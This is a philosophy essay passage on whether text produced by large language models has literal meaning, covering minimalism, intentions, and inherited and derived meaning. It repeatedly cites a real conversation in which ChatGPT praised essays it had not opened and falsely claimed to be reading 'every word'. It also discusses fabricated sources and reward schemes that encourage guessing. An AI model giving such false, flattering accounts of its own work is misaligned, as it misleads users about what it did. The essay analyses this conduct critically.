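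Borg said that getting LLMs to aim at truth would be very hard because truth is difficult to "operationalise", or turn into something a programmer can measure. But it is easy to measure whether the answer to a sum is true, and her description leaves out a kind of training that relies on such checks, which became important around the time of the interview. Developers now also give models mathematics and programming problems, have a program check the answers, and reward the correct ones. This is much closer to aiming at the truth, and it has made models far better at such problems.

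Rewards for correct answers can still encourage a model to bluff. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, but nothing by answering "I don't know". If developers deduct a point for each wrong answer, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so admitting ignorance is better. How developers score answers therefore matters, as well as whether they can check them.

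Programs cannot check the answers to many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether Guinzburg's essay is stunning. But a program could check whether ChatGPT had opened the link before praising the linked text, and whether a phrase it quoted was in that text. Developers could therefore train against some of ChatGPT's worst failures in that conversation. Borg's point about operationalising truth applies better to the praise than to those failures.

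Chatbots still invent sources. Stone and Stojnić, writing in June 2026, call fabrication a serious obstacle to using these systems where the stakes are high, and mention legal cases and government reports that it has damaged. They say it persists because a chatbot merely samples from text that is likely given its training data from the internet. This explanation is incomplete for current chatbots, since later training changes which answers are likely and many chatbots can search for sources. The conversation they analyse in most detail is from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

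Borg's advice about chatbots, "do not trust them", is partly advice about the systems of 2024, and better models could make it out of date one topic at a time. People rely on calculators, which don't aim at anything, because calculators are nearly always right. If a chatbot were as reliable about capital cities, it would be reasonable to accept its answer without looking it up, whatever its aims. But that accuracy wouldn't make it a good conversational partner in Borg's sense, because a reader would also need grounds for relying on what it leaves out and on what it says about itself.

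## Does text produced without intentions mean anything?

Borg's advice to check what a chatbot tells you assumes that its sentences are true or false. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject that assumption. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and beliefs.
2. LLMs do not have intentions and beliefs of that kind.
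3. So the outputs of LLMs have no literal meaning.

The conclusion is about the sentences as well as the machine, so it contradicts what Borg told Mölder. Because the argument is valid, she has to reject a premise. She left open whether LLMs have intentions, so she cannot rely on rejecting (2) and has to reject (1).

### The bat in the window

The case for (1) begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they think she said something true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although all the public cues favoured the other meaning. When an LLM produces the same string, no intention determines which meaning "bat" has.

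A minimalist can accept this verdict, since Sita's intention, like the biology teacher's, only settled which of two sentences she uttered. Without an intention, it may be indeterminate which of the two an LLM has produced, but it doesn't follow that it has produced neither. "A bat is smaller than a bus" is true on both readings, so it would be true whichever sentence the LLM had produced.

Pronouns are harder for Borg. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the second sentence is probably about Maya wearing her own glasses, but if Sita is short-sighted, it may be about Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can determine who is meant. Borg says the same about demonstratives, so she faces the same difficulty here as with ChatGPT's "them".

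Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last example is "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres. He is tall for his age but short for a human being, and they say the speaker's intention supplies the comparison. A minimalist could treat "tall" like "ready", with the same drawbacks. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for an LLM that takes the comparison from a user's prompt. That exception could cover much of what chatbots write, because they mostly respond to prompts. If a question about five-year-olds can settle what "tall" means in the answer, a question about flying mammals should be able to settle what "bat" means. Yet they hold that when an LLM mentions bats in answer to such a question, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word refers to.

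### Something in the boot

These examples would not show that *all* the outputs are meaningless, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. The marks that make up a sentence have no meaning by themselves. People could have given them any of infinitely many meanings, and settled on their conventions largely by accident. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the back of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker's intention has to determine which conventions govern her words. This applies even to unambiguous words, such as those in "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

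They don't think speakers can mean whatever they like. In Toronto, Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her. But she doesn't need to think about conventions. The intentions they require are implicit, and a small child can have them. Having them means that she has a concept for each word she understands and that those concepts lead her to say what she does.

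This general claim belongs to metasemantics, because it is about what gives a string its meaning. Minimalism does not answer it. The axiom that "Madrid" refers to Madrid is about an English word, and it does not apply to a string that only looks like English. To show that Claude's output has a literal content, a minimalist needs two premises:

1. Every well-formed declarative sentence of English has minimal content.
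2. The string that Claude produced is a well-formed declarative sentence of English.

Minimalism supplies only the first. Borg asserted the second when she called LLM outputs well-constructed sentences of a natural language, but some philosophers deny it. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) reports Stefano Predelli's view that machine-generated text contains no words, because only an intentional agent can produce words.

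A string needs more than the right shape to be English. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the ant has not written a sentence. So if Borg is right, something besides its shape must make Claude's string English, without requiring a current intention.

In a 2008 paper, Borg suggested that intentions may be needed to establish a convention without being needed each time somebody follows it (reported in Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*). So even if language originally depended on intentions, it doesn't directly follow that using it now does. But this leaves open what following an established convention requires, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that it requires an intention too.

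### Inheriting words

Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, uses David Kaplan's distinction between two views of meaning to describe what kind of meaning machine text might have. On a "subjectivist" view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a "consumerist" view, they get it from the language, regardless of what the person using them has in mind. Pepp thinks human language has both kinds of meaning and LLM text has only the second. Borg agrees that a sentence can get its meaning from the language, but she excludes the speaker's contribution from literal content except in cases such as demonstratives. The distinction does not yet explain how a string produced by a machine comes to belong to the language.

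Grindrod offers two explanations. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who thought that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Producers of the practice deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information. Consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. LLMs would then be consumers of every name, since they have stored much of this information but have never dealt with a bearer directly.

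Evans himself required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because many people and places share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement, so shared names become a problem again. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If the name refers to whoever was the main source of its uses in the training text, the chatbot may be referring to a famous boxer instead of the customer. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later events in a conversation can help settle whom a name referred to. This would be hard for Borg to accept, because hearers would sometimes have to wait to find out what a sentence had expressed.

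The second explanation is Millikan's. On her account, a word gets its meaning on an occasion from its history, provided that the function it has served helps explain why someone has reproduced it. The function of "bat" plays no part in explaining the ant's trail, but Grindrod argues that it does help explain an LLM's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used the word. Of these proposals, this one fits best with what Borg has written about word meaning. A sceptic can object that the model learns only the statistical traces that the function has left in the text. Grindrod grants that the function explains a machine's use of a word differently from how it explains a person's.

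Both explanations are mainly about words. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how a new sentence as a whole could have derived meaning, the kind a text has only because of its relation to other users of language. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still means what the original meant, though nobody intended to make it. But LLMs write sentences that nobody has written before. A program that picks single words at random from a library might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would keep its meaning but that the string would not really be a sentence, because the words fit together by accident. In an LLM's output this is no accident, because whether the model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on.

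Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that LLMs are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. Developers who trained an LLM on English\* would get the same model with the same outputs. This is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English\* as from the matching page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The copy would mean whatever the original meant in the language of the people who wrote it. Two identical LLMs could likewise produce English in one community and English\* in another.

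If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the minimalist's second premise is true. She doesn't have to treat the content of machine-generated text as inferior, because once a string counts as an English sentence, the axioms give it the same minimal content whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Saying "bat" for "racket"

Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that intentions do not determine which word someone has used even in human speech. A tennis player who means to say "racket" may say "bat" by mistake, but she has still used the word "bat". On their account, the word she has used depends on which item her language system selected from her mental vocabulary, and whether that item's history leads back to the coining of the word. "Racket" for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

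Stone and Stojnić find something similar in LLMs. During training, occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" push the model's representation one way, and occurrences near "din" and "banging" push it another. The trained model therefore selects one word or the other, and each traces back to people's uses of it. This also weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for their second premise. They say that an LLM encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever it means. That is true only of the first step of processing, after which current models adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that telling two uses apart is not the same as knowing what either means, but Stone and Stojnić don't require the model to know this.

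They say that a word has its conventional meaning once a system has produced it. Somebody who says "Rats belong to the cat family" by a slip of the tongue has said something false, even if everyone knows she meant cats. A chatbot's words can have these meanings without the chatbot taking part in the conventions, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. They call meaning a low bar, and would count the output of a mindless program that stitched together passages from other texts as meaningful.

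Slips show that a speaker can use a word she did not intend. But the tennis player did intend to speak English, and the general argument about the boot requires only that intention. A better test would be someone with no intention to say anything, such as a person who mutters "The train leaves at nine" in her sleep. Her words seem to form an English sentence, which is false if the train leaves at ten. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that her concepts still led her to produce the words, which is most of what they mean by an implicit intention. The dispute is then less about intentions in the ordinary sense than about whether anything inside an LLM functions as a concept.

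Borg seems to want an answer that doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine, whereas Stone and Stojnić need evidence about how the machine selects its words.

### Marion Starlight

Inherited meaning cannot explain how a name that nobody has used before refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data used it for him, so its reference cannot be inherited from that data.

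Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name's reference could come from the people involved, perhaps because the user who set the task intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description. They object that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt. They suggest that the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to him. On one philosophical theory, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should take the case as some evidence that LLMs have beliefs and intentions.

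Stone and Stojnić reply that the facts can determine what a text refers to without any intention. They say that if a friend playing the same game had Paul Barras in mind but mixed up the history, the text would still be about Robespierre. This is far from obvious, since many people would say that the friend had got Barras wrong, much as Sita got the bat wrong.

Borg's theory gives no special help with "Marion Starlight", because English has no axiom for that name. She could let the user's intention supply an axiom and accept that the name refers to nothing when the prompt is random. This would not affect the case of "Madrid".

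### Pretending that somebody wrote it

Anyone who calls LLM outputs meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced the text. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the LLM answers that a bat can, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer is relevant and likely to teach her something only on that reading. On their account, she can gain knowledge this way even though the text has no meaning.

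Mallory similarly holds that chatbot text is literally meaningless but meaningful in a game of make-believe. People can learn real facts from such games. If you hear that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot.

These accounts explain well why chatbots are useful, but they rely on the content that minimalism describes. A reader who pretends that a competent speaker wrote "Madrid is the capital of Spain" still has to work out from the sentence's words and grammar what such a speaker would have said. The sceptic can accept that derivation and denies only that the machine's string has the resulting content.

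### "Every word"

Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT is useful for comparing the two views. After several rounds of praise, she asked whether it was "actually reading these", and it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." Stone and Stojnić call such claims false. They can be right only if the sentence has a truth condition, which depends on what "I" and "them" refer to.

If only a being with intentions can count as the speaker, "I" may refer to nothing here. But a minimalist can say that "I" refers to whatever produces the sentence, which here is ChatGPT. Such words do not always require an intention to refer to a particular individual. Stone and Stojnić point out that "you" in a bank's form letter refers to customers its designers never met. "ChatGPT" could mean the model, the copy of it that handled this conversation, or the whole product, but the verdict is the same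 in each case, because none of them had retrieved the essays.

The "them" in ChatGPT's earlier promise to judge the essays "by reading them" is easier to explain than it first seemed. Guinzburg had intentions, so on Borg's account the "these" in her question refers to the essays she had linked to, and "them" takes its reference from "these". "That bottle", said of a row of bottles nobody has mentioned, has no earlier phrase to take its reference from, so Borg can treat the two cases differently.

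Something still has to make "them" refer back to "these". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that this takes an intention. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language do it and, unlike Borg, they think such rules also fix the reference of demonstratives. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear this as a mistake, as if "her" had to mean Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense. If hearers were looking for the most plausible intention, they should settle on Thatcher at once. Instead they seem to follow a rule that, when two clauses are parallel, a pronoun in object position refers to the object of the first. (Stressing "her" changes the effect.) Borg could accept rules like this for pronouns that refer back, and still say that intentions fix the reference of "that bottle".

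With both references fixed, the sentence is true if and only if ChatGPT was reading every word of Guinzburg's essays. It wasn't, so the sentence is false. The ant's trail could not be false in this way, because it has no content about the world.

A sceptic can avoid the word "false" by saying that the sentence would have been false if a competent speaker had produced it. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and fear that they lead to the view that all meaning depends on the interpreter. The second complaint is unfair to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who have a principled reason for treating people differently from machines. But on their view, if hidden human workers had written the same replies, as Stone and Stojnić imagine, the sentence about reading every word would have been false. Because a machine wrote it, it was neither true nor false, and so, oddly, Guinzburg could not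 have known which it was without finding out who or what was writing to her. On Borg's view, she could tell that the sentence was false once she knew that whatever was answering her had not opened the links.
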